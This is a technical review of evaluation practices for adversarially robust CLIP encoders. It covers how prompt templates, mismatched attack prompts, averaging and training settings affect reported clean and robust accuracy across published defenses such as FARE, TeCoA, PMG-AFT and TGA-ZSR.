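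Accuracy changed more on some datasets than it did on average. On EuroSAT, the prompt "a centered satellite photo of a {}" raised clean accuracy from 16.4% to 20.3% but lowered robust accuracy from 11.0% to 9.2%. On DTD, "{} texture" raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points and robust accuracy by 1.2. Li and colleagues note that people had tuned these prompts by hand on the target datasets, so the prompts aren't entirely zero-shot. The test also changes only the words around the class names.

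Zhang and colleagues tried a wider range of templates on two robust encoders, TGA-ZSR and their own SAFT-L. They drew 13 templates at random from the list that Schlarmann and colleagues use for averaging, and attacked with PGD-100 at 1/255. The table shows five of the templates, with clean accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy after it, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10.

| Template | TGA-ZSR | SAFT-L |
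|---|---|---|
| This is a photo of a {} | 78.67 / 46.78 | 78.79 / 53.19 |
| a drawing of a {} | 78.06 / 46.82 | 78.31 / 53.32 |
| a toy {} | 75.68 / 45.86 | 74.96 / 50.62 |
| a photo of my {} | 74.03 / 44.30 | 75.21 / 50.18 |
| a photo of a clean {} | 74.85 / 43.62 | 76.01 / 49.99 |

Across all 13 templates, robust accuracy varied by 3.2 points for TGA-ZSR and 3.4 for SAFT-L. Clean accuracy varied by 4.6 and 3.9 points, respectively. SAFT-L was more robust with every template, by 4.8 to 7.0 points, so the wording doesn't explain its lead. But many published leads are smaller than three points, and using a different template for each method could easily reverse one of those.

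Changing the prompt can move clean and robust accuracy in opposite directions. For TGA-ZSR on CIFAR-10, changing "This is a photo of a {}" to "a toy {}" lowered clean accuracy from 85.90% to 84.58% but raised robust accuracy from 42.61% to 44.45%. The same change lowered both on STL-10.

Zhang and colleagues don't say which template the attack used. If the attack always used "This is a photo of a {}", the robust accuracies for the other 12 templates are too high.

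### Attacks with the same text, other text or no text

In the strictest test, the attacker uses the same prompts as the classifier, so the attack pushes the image across the boundary that determines its label.

If the attacker uses different prompts from the evaluation, the attack is aimed at a different boundary. Suppose the attack in the earlier example could turn an embedding by 12° instead of 8°, enough to push the cat image, at 75°, past either boundary. An attack computed for template A that stops at its first success might leave the image at 81°, where template B would still classify it as a cat. The image would then count as robust under template B, even though an attack computed for template B would have succeeded.

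In many dimensions, the direction of the push can also be wrong. Write w for the difference between two text embeddings under the classifier's prompts, and w′ for the same difference under the attacker's. If the attack moves the image embedding a distance r straight along −w′, the classifier's score difference changes by

$$-\,r\,\|w\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between w and w′. With cos θ = 0.8, a fifth of the effect is lost. (This leaves out the rescaling of the image embedding and the limits on which directions the attacker can reach.) The attack has only transferred imperfectly from one classifier to another, as a static attack does when it meets a test-time defense.

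Li and colleagues measured the mismatch by combining six classifier prompts with six attacker prompts. The table shows some of their results as robust accuracy averaged over 11 datasets. The encoder is almost certainly their TeCoA model, tested at 4/255, because undefended CLIP would score near zero at that perturbation size.

| Classifier's prompt | Attack uses the same prompt | Attack uses "a photo of a {}" | Attack uses random letters before the class name |
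|---|---|---|---|
| {} | 9.97 | 10.47 | 12.18 |
| a photo of a {} | 10.40 | 10.40 | 13.61 |
| an image of a {} | 10.42 | 10.47 | 13.40 |
| this is a photo of a {} | 10.61 | 10.55 | 13.81 |
| Random digits, then {} | 9.40 | 10.16 | 11.07 |
| Random letters, then {} | 8.53 | 9.72 | 8.53 |

The choice among the three ordinary sentences hardly matters. Measured robustness differs by only 0.2 points between them when the attack uses the same prompt as the classifier, and guessing the wrong sentence weakens the attack by at most 0.3 points. Keeping an ordinary prompt secret therefore gives almost no protection. But an attack that uses random letters as its prompt makes the same classifier look about three points more robust. The matching prompt gave the strongest attack in five of the six cases and was within 0.06 points of the strongest in the sixth.

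The mismatch is much larger for learned prompts. Li and colleagues' method replaces the words around the class name with trained vectors, which need not correspond to real words, and leaves the encoder frozen. They trained two versions on each target dataset, one in which all classes share the same vectors and one in which each class has its own.

| Learned context | Attack uses the learned prompts | Attack uses any of the six other prompts |
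|---|---|---|
| Shared by all classes | 24.76 | 35.26 to 37.92 |
| Separate for each class | 27.05 | 42.04 to 44.17 |

Attacking these classifiers with the prompt "a photo of a {}" would overstate their robustness by 10 to 15 points. For their main results, Li and colleagues use the attack with the same prompt as the classifier. They report attacks with other prompts to show that none is stronger.

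Learned prompts still improve robustness. Under AutoAttack, average robust accuracy rose from 8.55% with handwritten prompts to 22.47% with a separate learned context for each class. But these prompts were trained on the target dataset, so this is no longer zero-shot classification. In a fairer zero-shot test, Li and colleagues learned a single "word" on ImageNet and used it on ten other datasets. Average robust accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 10.4% to 12.1%, and on Oxford Pets from 14.6% to 21.9%.

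Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness* by searching for prompts made of actual words. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that adding learned prompts improves robustness more than making one prompt longer.

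An attack can also work without text, by pushing the image embedding as far as possible from its original position. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* compares this attack with two text-based attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images. The figures are average cosine similarities after each attack.

| Attack | To the original image | To the class label | To a caption of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
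| Away from the class label | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Away from the original embedding, no text | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Away from the caption | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

The text-free attack moves the image's embedding furthest from the original, but it lowers the similarity to the label less than the label attack does. Su and Balogh likewise found that a text-free attack on undefended CLIP was less effective than one that used the labels. A classifier tested only with text-free attacks may therefore look more robust than it is.

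On the other hand, limiting how far an embedding can move would protect against every possible wording at once. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound for the original and fine-tuned embeddings of an image, and their proof works for any two image embeddings u and v and any text embedding t:

$$|\cos(u,t) - \cos(v,t)| \;\leq\; \frac{2\,\|u-v\|}{\max(\|u\|,\|v\|)}$$

The guarantee is hard to use in practice. If "cat" has a cosine of 0.27 and "dog" 0.25, the label is safe if both cosines change by less than 0.01. The bound ensures this only if the embedding moves by less than 0.5% of its length, and an attack such as PGD can't prove that it stays within that limit.

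### SAFT's similarity scores

Zhang and colleagues developed SAFT after seeing how attacked images scored against richer descriptions. They attacked images from six ImageNet animal classes to reduce their similarity to "A photo of a {label}", which fell for every image. Similarity to the richer CuPL descriptions fell for only 64.8% of the images. The WCA (weighted visual-text cross alignment) score, which compares patches of the image with the descriptions, fell for 28.6%. When a score did not fall, it rated the attacked image as a better match for the correct class than the clean image.

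They conclude that such images may fail to fool CLIP when it uses richer text. The scores don't establish this, because CLIP picks the class with the highest similarity. An image's similarity to "platypus" could rise by 0.01 while its similarity to "beaver" rises by 0.05, and CLIP would then classify it as a beaver. The attack also never used the descriptions, so this is another case of mismatched prompts. WCA also changes how CLIP processes the image, so its result isn't due to wording alone. Accuracy under an attack that directly targets the CuPL or WCA scores would be better evidence.

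### Better text during training

SAFT trains the encoder against attacks that lower an image's average similarity to five descriptions of its class, but otherwise uses TGA-ZSR's loss. SAFT-L takes its descriptions from a language model, and SAFT-M takes them from a model that is also given example images. Zhang and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet and tested on it and 15 other datasets with attacks of size 1/255. The averages below leave out TinyImageNet.

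| Method | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.08 | 26.00 | 23.64 |
| PMG-AFT | 37.42 | 27.54 | 26.69 |
| FARE | 58.68 | 17.88 | not reported |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.58 | 31.50 | 28.89 |
| SAFT-M | 56.01 | 33.78 | not reported |
| SAFT-L | 55.27 | 35.35 | 30.06 |

SAFT-L's lead over TGA-ZSR shrank from 3.85 points under PGD-100 to 1.17 under AutoAttack. When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet instead, SAFT-L's robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 30.82%, below TeCoA's 31.29% and PMG-AFT's 32.78%, although its clean accuracy was at least eight points higher than theirs.

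It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the descriptions. Zhang and colleagues tried one to ten descriptions per class on TinyImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, four datasets that also appear in the final results. Average robust accuracy was 53.21% with five descriptions, but 45.35% with four and 48.62% with six. The other nine settings average 47.1%, the same as TGA-ZSR's average on those four datasets. There is no obvious reason why five descriptions should work so much better than four or six, so the headline gain may partly reflect a lucky setting.

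The results for the larger ViT-L/14 model appear to contain a copying error. SAFT-L has exactly the same accuracy with and without an attack on STL-10, Oxford Pets and Flowers. Its listed robust accuracies average 55.74%, but the printed average is 53.52%, which suggests that someone copied the clean figures for these three datasets into the robust row. SAFT-L still leads FARE by 11 points on the other 12 datasets.

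*Quality Text, Robust Vision* also changes the text used in training. Its method, QT-AFT, adds detailed image captions to FARE's training, so the attacks used in training push each image away from its caption as well as from its original embedding. A vision-language model wrote the captions, which describe ImageNet images in about 50 words each. The results below are averages over 16 datasets for the ViT-B/16 model, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

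| Training text | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None (FARE) | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Class labels | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| Full captions | 51.6 | 25.8 |
| Captions from a smaller model | 50.9 | 24.7 |
| Nouns only | 51.1 | 25.6 |
| Captions without adjectives and adverbs | 51.1 | 24.3 |
| Captions without nouns | 49.9 | 23.2 |
| Captions with the words shuffled | 49.9 | 24.0 |

Training on captions helps more than training on labels, but it is less certain which kinds of words matter. Keeping only the nouns lowered robust accuracy by just 0.2 points. Removing the nouns lowered it by 2.6 points, but more than a third of that drop came from PCAM, where even a model that always predicts the same class does well. On DTD, where the classes are textures such as "striped", removing nouns raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%. The best training text may depend on the wording of the class names in the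 test dataset.

PCAM also affects the comparison on the larger ViT-L/14 model, where average robust accuracy is 24.7% for QT-AFT and 25.5% for FARE. On PCAM, FARE scores 48.0% with and without an attack, and QT-AFT scores 28.4% under attack. Without PCAM, QT-AFT has the higher average, 24.3% compared with 23.5% for FARE, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### An experiment to isolate the wording

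Li and colleagues varied ordinary prompt templates on one robust encoder, and Zhang and colleagues did so on two robust encoders trained in mostly the same way. Both used PGD-100 for those comparisons. Neither experiment tested several different robust encoders under a stronger attack while changing only the test template.

An experiment on prompt wording could use the published weights of TeCoA, FARE, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR. Each encoder would classify the same images with a single sentence, averaged templates, dataset-specific sentences and CuPL descriptions. The tester would run AutoAttack on each combination of encoder and prompts, using those same prompts, and then try the adversarial images made for the other prompts. An image would count as robust only if the classifier labeled every adversarial version of it correctly. A separate run would keep the template fixed and change the class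 names, for example from "boxer" to "boxer dog".

Comparing the encoders' ranking across all the prompts would show whether it depends on the wording. If it does, a comparison based on one template would not be enough to establish which encoder is more robust.

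## How do summary figures hide lost clean accuracy?

Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that PMG-AFT improves average clean accuracy by 8.72 points. That improvement is relative to TeCoA, which scores 46.99% in their results table, compared with 55.71% for PMG-AFT. Undefended CLIP scores 59.98%, so replacing it with PMG-AFT would lower average clean accuracy by 4.27 points.

### Improved compared with what?

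Comparing a defense with undefended CLIP shows how much ordinary performance a user gives up by adopting it. A comparison with another defense helps only users who have already decided to accept that loss in exchange for robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues remark that most users won't, which is a good reason to give the comparison with undefended CLIP first.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on clean TinyImageNet images. That model's clean accuracy was 54.76%, 5.22 points below the original CLIP's, and it gained no robustness. Fine-tuning on a small dataset lowers clean accuracy by itself, so PMG-AFT's loss may not be due to the attacks at all.

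Later papers tend to describe clean accuracy as "maintained" or "preserved". Yu and colleagues conclude that TGA-ZSR "maintains zero-shot clean accuracy". In *AGFT*, Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026) train CLIP to give attacked images a softened version of the class probabilities that the original model gives clean images. They describe the result as "maintaining the original capabilities of the pre-trained model". In the more recent *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) present TRAG, which penalizes changes to the image embedding, most heavily in directions that matter most to the text encoder.

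The table compares each model with undefended CLIP as tested in the same paper. Accuracies are averages in percent, and changes are in percentage points. TRAG was trained against attacks of 2/255 and the others against 1/255, and the datasets differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

| Model | Undefended CLIP, clean | Defended, clean | Change | Largest loss on one dataset | Change on the training dataset |
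|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | 59.98 | 55.71 | −4.27 | EuroSAT, −15.56 | −9.16 |
| TGA-ZSR | 64.42 | 56.44 | −7.98 | Food101, −26.30 | +18.46 |
| AGFT | 66.20 | 61.35 | −4.85 | EuroSAT, −20.34 | +0.58 |
| TRAG | 65.60 | 59.60 | −6.00 | EuroSAT, −20.92 | +9.27 |

All four models lose clean accuracy. For TGA-ZSR and TRAG, a large gain on the training dataset hides part of the loss, which is 9.7 and 7.0 points respectively when that dataset is excluded. A model that loses 20 points on satellite images should not be described as "maintaining" clean accuracy. The tradeoff may still be worthwhile. AGFT, for example, loses less than five points of clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy from 6.24% to 46.57% under a 20-step PGD attack at 1/255.

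*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also claims robustness "while preserving clean accuracy" in its abstract. The abstract gives no figure and names no model for comparison, so readers can't tell from it whether the method's clean accuracy matches that of undefended CLIP or only that of other defenses.

A defense can increase its lead in clean accuracy while its own clean accuracy falls, if its rivals lose accuracy faster. TRAG's clean accuracy is 1.8 points above that of its strongest rival when both train and face attacks at 1/255, and 5.6 points above at 4/255. Over the same range, TRAG's clean accuracy falls from 63.66% to 54.55%, so its loss compared with undefended CLIP grows from 1.9 to 11.1 points.

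### Losses that the average conceals

Even a comparison with undefended CLIP can mislead if it gives only the average. This table shows clean accuracy, in percent, on seven of the 13 datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues used. The budgets are those used in training.

| Dataset | Undefended CLIP | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 | FARE, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 99.3 | 93.4 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
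| Caltech-101 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 50.3 | 56.5 | 69.1 |
| Aircraft | 31.8 | 11.8 | 22.0 | 26.7 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 38.4 | 58.1 | 70.6 |
| Cars | 77.9 | 37.9 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all 13 | 73.1 | 54.2 | 61.1 | 67.0 |

TeCoA loses an average of 18.9 points of clean accuracy. It loses only 5.9 points on STL-10, but about 40 each on Cars, Flowers and EuroSAT. Those three datasets account for half of its total loss.

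The average is even less typical for FARE trained at 2/255. It loses 6.1 points of clean accuracy on average, but nearly half of that comes from EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, where it loses 37.2 points. Its median loss is 2.4 points, and it loses at most 8.6 points on any other dataset.

Reporting losses in percentage points also hides what share of the original accuracy is lost. TeCoA loses about 20 points on both Aircraft and CIFAR-100, which is 63% of undefended CLIP's accuracy on Aircraft but only 29% on CIFAR-100.

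Some losses don't show up in classification. Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into the chat model LLaVA and asked it questions about unmodified images. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, accuracy on general questions (the VQAv2 dataset) fell from 74.5% to 68.3%, a relative loss of about 8%. Accuracy on questions about text in the image (TextVQA) fell from 37.1% to 27.6%, a relative loss of about 26%. With the TeCoA encoder, also trained at 4/255, TextVQA accuracy fell to 20.7%.

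Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a model is. In tests by Cui and colleagues, undefended CLIP's confidence on clean images averaged 63.5%. AGFT's averaged 23.7%, although it classified about 61% of clean images correctly. Rescaling AGFT's scores could restore its confidence without changing any predicted label, but a system that acts only on confident answers would need that correction first. Lu and colleagues found that attacks can cause the opposite problem by making undefended CLIP more confident in its answers. Their training method uses the overall size of the class scores as well as their proportions.

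### The training budget as a dial

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues describe the training budget, the size of the attacks used in training, as a way to control this tradeoff. They trained FARE and TeCoA at two budgets each and tested all four models against attacks of both sizes. These are the models' average accuracies over 13 datasets, in percent.

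| Model | Training budget | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

Doubling the size of the attacks used in training lowers each method's clean accuracy by about six points, but raises robust accuracy at 4/255 by 11.9 points for FARE and 4.9 for TeCoA. At 2/255, the TeCoA model trained on larger attacks does slightly worse than the one trained on smaller attacks.

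The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. For a smaller FARE model, Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower of two rates, which raised clean accuracy from 44.4% to 48.6% but lowered robust accuracy at 4/255 from 23.8% to 21.9%.

Adding a term to the training loss can also trade clean accuracy for robustness. Without its last loss term, PMG-AFT scores 58.28% on clean images and 28.44% under attack. That term, which Wang and colleagues call L_clean, compares predictions for attacked and clean images. Adding it lowers clean accuracy to 55.72%, despite the name, and raises accuracy under attack to 32.04%.

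Some training settings are simply bad. Cui and colleagues retrained PMG-AFT on ImageNet with five learning rates. The results below are averages over 15 datasets, under PGD attacks at 1/255.

| Learning rate | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 59.77 | 40.86 |
| 0.00001 | 59.23 | 41.66 |
| 0.00002 | 57.67 | 42.08 |
| 0.00004 | 55.11 | 42.04 |
| 0.00005 (original) | 53.87 | 41.54 |

Wang and colleagues chose PMG-AFT's original learning rate for the smaller TinyImageNet. A rate of 0.00001 gives better results on both measures, and Cui and colleagues fairly used it in their comparison. AGFT's lead over PMG-AFT in clean accuracy is 2.1 points at that rate, but would have been 7.5 points at the original one.

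### A better tradeoff, or another point on the same one?

When both are trained at 2/255, FARE has 7.0 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA. Its robust accuracy is 0.5 points lower against attacks at 2/255 and 6.5 points lower at 4/255.

The test at 2/255, the attack size both models trained on, favors FARE. Its accuracy under attack is half a point lower than TeCoA's, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while its clean accuracy is seven points higher. At 4/255, however, FARE loses nearly as much accuracy under attack as it gains on clean images. A skeptic could conclude that FARE hasn't improved the tradeoff, and that training TeCoA on weaker attacks might produce much the same model.

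A tester can compare FARE and TeCoA by training models with each method at several perturbation budgets, attacking every model in the same way, and plotting a curve of robust accuracy against clean accuracy for each method. If FARE's curve lies above TeCoA's, FARE is more robust at the same clean accuracy. If the curves coincide, the two methods differ only in the balance their developers chose between clean and robust accuracy.

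Every point on a curve must be tested with the same attack. The main comparisons of training budgets for AGFT and TRAG change the test budget along with the training budget, so a drop in robust accuracy reflects both the change in the model and the stronger attack.

A cheaper way to draw a curve is to interpolate between the weights of the original encoder and those of the robust one:

$$\theta_w = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{CLIP}} + w\,\theta_{\text{robust}}, \qquad 0 \leq w \leq 1$$

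At w = 0 the model is undefended CLIP, and at w = 1 it is the fully fine-tuned model. Models at values in between need to be tested but not trained further. For example, a tester could adjust w until TeCoA matches FARE's clean accuracy of 67.0%. If TeCoA's robust accuracy at 4/255 were then at least 20.5%, the skeptic would be right about that attack.

Nobody has published that test, but the existing results already favor FARE. Trained at 4/255, FARE beats both TeCoA models on all three averages. Its lead over the TeCoA model trained at 4/255 is tiny under the larger attack, but it beats the one trained at 2/255 by 1.1 points on clean images, 2.3 under the 2/255 attack and 5.4 under the 4/255 attack. FARE could not beat that model on every average if both methods lay on the same curve.

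The results for LLaVA agree. With encoders trained at 2/255, its average clean score on four captioning and question-answering datasets is 71.1 using FARE and 61.6 using TeCoA. FARE also scores higher under attack, 33.2 to 28.3 at 2/255 and 20.1 to 19.0 at 4/255. With the chat model OpenFlamingo, however, TeCoA scores slightly higher under attack at 4/255, 13.3 to 11.9.

Results for two models can be enough to test whether another defense improves the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy, because the defense must beat a random mix of the two. Suppose a system sends each image, with equal probability, to undefended CLIP or to FARE trained at 4/255. Its clean accuracy would be 67.1%, the average of the two. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 would be 16.2%, even if the attacker knew which model would receive each image. FARE trained at 2/255 has almost the same clean accuracy as this mix, but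 its robust accuracy is 20.5% at 4/255. At 2/255, it reaches 43.1%, compared with 23.0% for the mix.

The same method helps with the smaller ViT-B/32 models, where the comparison is less clear. When both are trained at 1/255, FARE scores 60.5% on clean images and TeCoA 53.1%, but TeCoA leads by 6.5 points under attack at 2/255 and by 6.7 at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/32 FARE model at 4/255. Choosing between the two FARE models by coin flip would give an average of 54.6% on clean images, 26.9% at 2/255 and 12.4% at 4/255, compared with 53.1%, 26.6% and 9.6% for TeCoA. FARE's 0.3-point advantage at 2/255 is too small to mean much, but the skeptic's explanation doesn't fit these results well either.

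Wang and colleagues plot the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy with one point per method, including one for interpolated weights, and PMG-AFT scores highest on both. This shows that PMG-AFT beats the other methods at the settings tested, but not how those methods would do at other settings. Yu and colleagues also plot one point per method, and they draw larger points for the methods whose tradeoff they judge to be better.

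Cui and colleagues plot several settings for each method, which is much more informative. AGFT's chosen setting, with 61.35% clean and 46.57% robust accuracy, beats all five versions of PMG-AFT on both measures. Among the other settings they tested, the one with the highest clean accuracy reaches 63.23%, but its robust accuracy is only 33.29%. Compared with the chosen setting, it gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy but loses 13.3 points of robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is still three points below that of undefended CLIP.

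Cui and colleagues vary the weight on TRAG's penalty for changing the embedding. A higher weight raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. At every weight they tested, TRAG outperforms every other method in their main table on both measures. This is strong evidence for TRAG, though the comparison includes only one setting for each of the other methods.

### Combining the two accuracies

Some papers merge clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R into one score. The arithmetic and harmonic means are

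$$A = \frac{C+R}{2}, \qquad H = \frac{2CR}{C+R}$$

The next table applies both to the averages of Schlarmann and colleagues, with robust accuracy at 4/255.

| Model (training budget) | Clean | Robust | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 36.6 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0 | 27.0 | 43.5 | 37.2 |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0 | 20.5 | 43.8 | 31.4 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2 | 31.9 | 43.1 | 40.2 |
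| FARE (4/255) | 61.1 | 32.4 | 46.8 | 42.3 |

The ranking depends on which mean is used and on the strength of the attack. FARE trained at 4/255 comes first under both the arithmetic and harmonic means. The arithmetic mean puts FARE trained at 2/255 just ahead of TeCoA trained at 4/255, but the harmonic mean puts it almost nine points behind. If robust accuracy is measured at 2/255 instead, both means favor FARE.

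The arithmetic mean weights clean and robust accuracy equally, while the harmonic mean gives more weight to whichever is lower. If clean accuracy is C and robust accuracy is R, a small gain in robust accuracy raises the harmonic mean as much as a gain (C/R)² times as large in clean accuracy. One point of robust accuracy is therefore equivalent to about 11 points of clean accuracy for FARE trained at 2/255, and about three for TeCoA trained at 4/255.

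Both formulas can give misleading results. The arithmetic mean gives undefended CLIP a decent score of 36.6, even though every attack on it succeeds. The harmonic mean gives it zero, which is lower than the 6.9 that a model would get on these datasets by always predicting the same class.

Yu and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of clean and robust accuracy to show the effect of each part of TGA-ZSR. The mean is 34.66 for undefended CLIP, 37.21 for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and 49.22 for the full method. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning raises the mean by only 2.55 points, because robust accuracy rises from 4.90% to 29.45% while clean accuracy falls from 64.42% to 44.97%. They also report the mean when comparing training settings on held-out images. The setting they chose had the highest mean, although another was 0.3 points more robust and 1.9 points less accurate on clean images.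 The chosen setting would also have had the highest harmonic mean.

A weighted mean has a clearer meaning. If a share q of all images is adversarial, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,C + q\,R$$

The arithmetic mean of clean and robust accuracy assumes that half of all images are adversarial, a share few users would expect. When FARE is trained and tested at 4/255, it classifies more images correctly than undefended CLIP only if attackers have altered more than 27% of them. When it is trained and tested at 2/255, the threshold is about 12%.

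A defense can still be worthwhile when attacks are rare, because these thresholds count every error equally, while an attacker usually picks the images where an error does the most damage. A company filtering banned images may accept many ordinary mistakes to prevent a few caused by attacks. That choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does in the application.

Cui and colleagues report another useful measure for TRAG, the share of undefended CLIP's correct answers that a defended model keeps under attack. On 15 datasets, TRAG keeps 46.26%, FARE 39.70% and TeCoA 34.50%. A model can't raise this score with images that undefended CLIP originally got wrong. But the score doesn't show whether the defended model lost an answer only under attack or was already wrong on the clean image. Reporting the same share for clean images would separate the two losses.

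A combined score also requires clean and robust accuracy to come from the same trained model. As far as the paper shows, AGFT's results meet this condition. It reports clean, PGD and AutoAttack accuracy side by side for each training budget, and it uses a single choice of its two main settings. TGA-ZSR's results don't meet the condition, because its clean accuracy of 56.44% and its AutoAttack score come from different models.

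## Why do papers report different numbers for the same method?

Wang et al. and Yu et al. ran what looks like the same experiment. Both fine-tuned the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on TinyImageNet against attacks of size 1/255, then tested it on the same 16 datasets with attacks of the same size. Both report results for undefended CLIP, TeCoA and PMG-AFT. The table gives their averages in percent.

| Model and test | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Difference in points |
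|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP, clean | 59.98 | 64.42 | 4.44 |
| TeCoA, clean | 46.99 | 45.81 | −1.18 |
| PMG-AFT, clean | 55.71 | 46.60 | −9.11 |
| TeCoA, PGD (10 and 100 steps) | 26.96 | 28.06 | 1.10 |
| PMG-AFT, PGD (10 and 100 steps) | 31.95 | 32.51 | 0.56 |
| TeCoA, AutoAttack | 10.33 | 26.55 | 16.22 |
| PMG-AFT, AutoAttack | 17.91 | 30.78 | 12.87 |

The two papers report very similar numbers under PGD but very different ones under AutoAttack. They even report different clean accuracy for undefended CLIP, which neither group trained.

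### One undefended model, two clean accuracies

Clean accuracy is measured without an attack, and both groups presumably loaded the same public weights, so the 4.44-point gap can only come from the test images, their labels, the preprocessing or the class descriptions. Three datasets account for the whole gap.

| Dataset | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 32.42 | 85.34 |
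| Flowers | 48.82 | 65.47 |
| Aircraft | 8.70 | 20.25 |
| Average of the other 13 | 66.9 | 66.1 |

The 32.42% on Caltech-101 is almost certainly due to a mistake in the setup. In the same table, undefended CLIP gets 84.76% on Caltech-256, a similar collection of object photographs with more than twice as many classes. If the list of class names didn't match the labels, many correct answers would have been counted as wrong. This would also shrink the differences between the models' scores, which are close, with TeCoA at 28.32% and PMG-AFT at 30.46%. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, TeCoA is 10.7 points below undefended CLIP on this dataset. But the mismatched list is a conjecture, and neither paper gives the class names it used.

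The gaps on Flowers and Aircraft are small enough that different class names or prompts might explain them, but Yu and colleagues don't give their prompt template.

### Two different models called PMG-AFT

A fairer comparison of the fine-tuned models uses only the 13 datasets on which the two groups report similar results for undefended CLIP. On these, PMG-AFT averages 62.4% accuracy on clean images in its developers' paper (using the corrected PCAM result explained below) and 48.3% in the paper by Yu and colleagues. Because no attack is involved, this 14-point gap means that the two groups trained substantially different models.

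Yu and colleagues' version is much more accurate than the original on TinyImageNet, the training dataset, but less accurate on the other datasets. It scores 67.11% on clean TinyImageNet images, compared with 46.87% for the original. On Food101 it scores 37.47%, compared with 66.40%.

Both papers also include a control model fine-tuned on clean TinyImageNet images. Its accuracy on that dataset is 58.59% in one paper and 79.04% in Yu and colleagues' paper. So the training differed even without any attack or defense, and Yu and colleagues' procedure fit the model much more closely to TinyImageNet.

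The learning rate is one likely reason. Wang and colleagues used 0.00005. Yu and colleagues used 0.0001 for adversarial fine-tuning, though they don't say whether they also used it for the methods they compared with their own. Cui and colleagues found that a higher learning rate lowers PMG-AFT's clean accuracy, so doubling it could well matter.

This affects the TGA-ZSR paper's main claim about clean accuracy, that TGA-ZSR beats PMG-AFT by 9.84 points (56.44% to 46.60%). The PMG-AFT paper reports 55.71% for its method, which would reduce the lead to 0.73 points. Even that lead is overstated, because the 55.71% average includes the dubious Caltech-101 result. On the 13 comparable datasets, PMG-AFT's originally reported accuracy is higher than TGA-ZSR's, at 62.4% to 58.6%.

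The two papers' results can be compared using undefended CLIP as a common reference, although subtracting one paper's average from another's is usually a bad idea. On those 13 datasets, the original PMG-AFT scores 4.5 points below undefended CLIP in its own paper, and TGA-ZSR scores 7.6 points below it in its own paper. This doesn't make the original PMG-AFT the better model overall, because it is less robust.

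### What could explain the AutoAttack gap

The papers document some of the differences between the two experiments and leave others open.

| Possible cause | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0001, not stated separately for baselines |
| Attack steps in training | Two in one passage, ten in others | Two |
| Temperature in the loss | Missing from the printed formula | Included in the printed formula |
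| Start of the PGD attack | Random point within the budget | Clean image |
| Step size of the PGD test | Not stated | 1/255 |
| Size of the attacked images | 224 by 224 pixels | Not stated |
| Numerical precision | Not stated | Not stated |

The results for undefended CLIP suggest that Yu and colleagues' higher scores don't come from a weaker AutoAttack run. Their attack left the model with 0.09% accuracy, compared with 1.74% for Wang and colleagues.

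Image size can't be the main cause either. It matters most for datasets of tiny images such as CIFAR-10, but the gap is larger on Oxford Pets, which consists of ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, TeCoA scores 9.96% in one paper and 28.18% in the other, compared with 5.44% and 34.81% on Oxford Pets.

More plausibly, Wang and colleagues trained less robust models and tested them with a weaker PGD attack. Undefended CLIP kept 17.38% accuracy under their PGD-10, but 4.90% under the PGD-100 of Yu and colleagues. A weak attack on a less robust model can give about the same score as a stronger attack on a more robust one. The close agreement under PGD would then be a coincidence, and the difference between the models would show up under AutoAttack.

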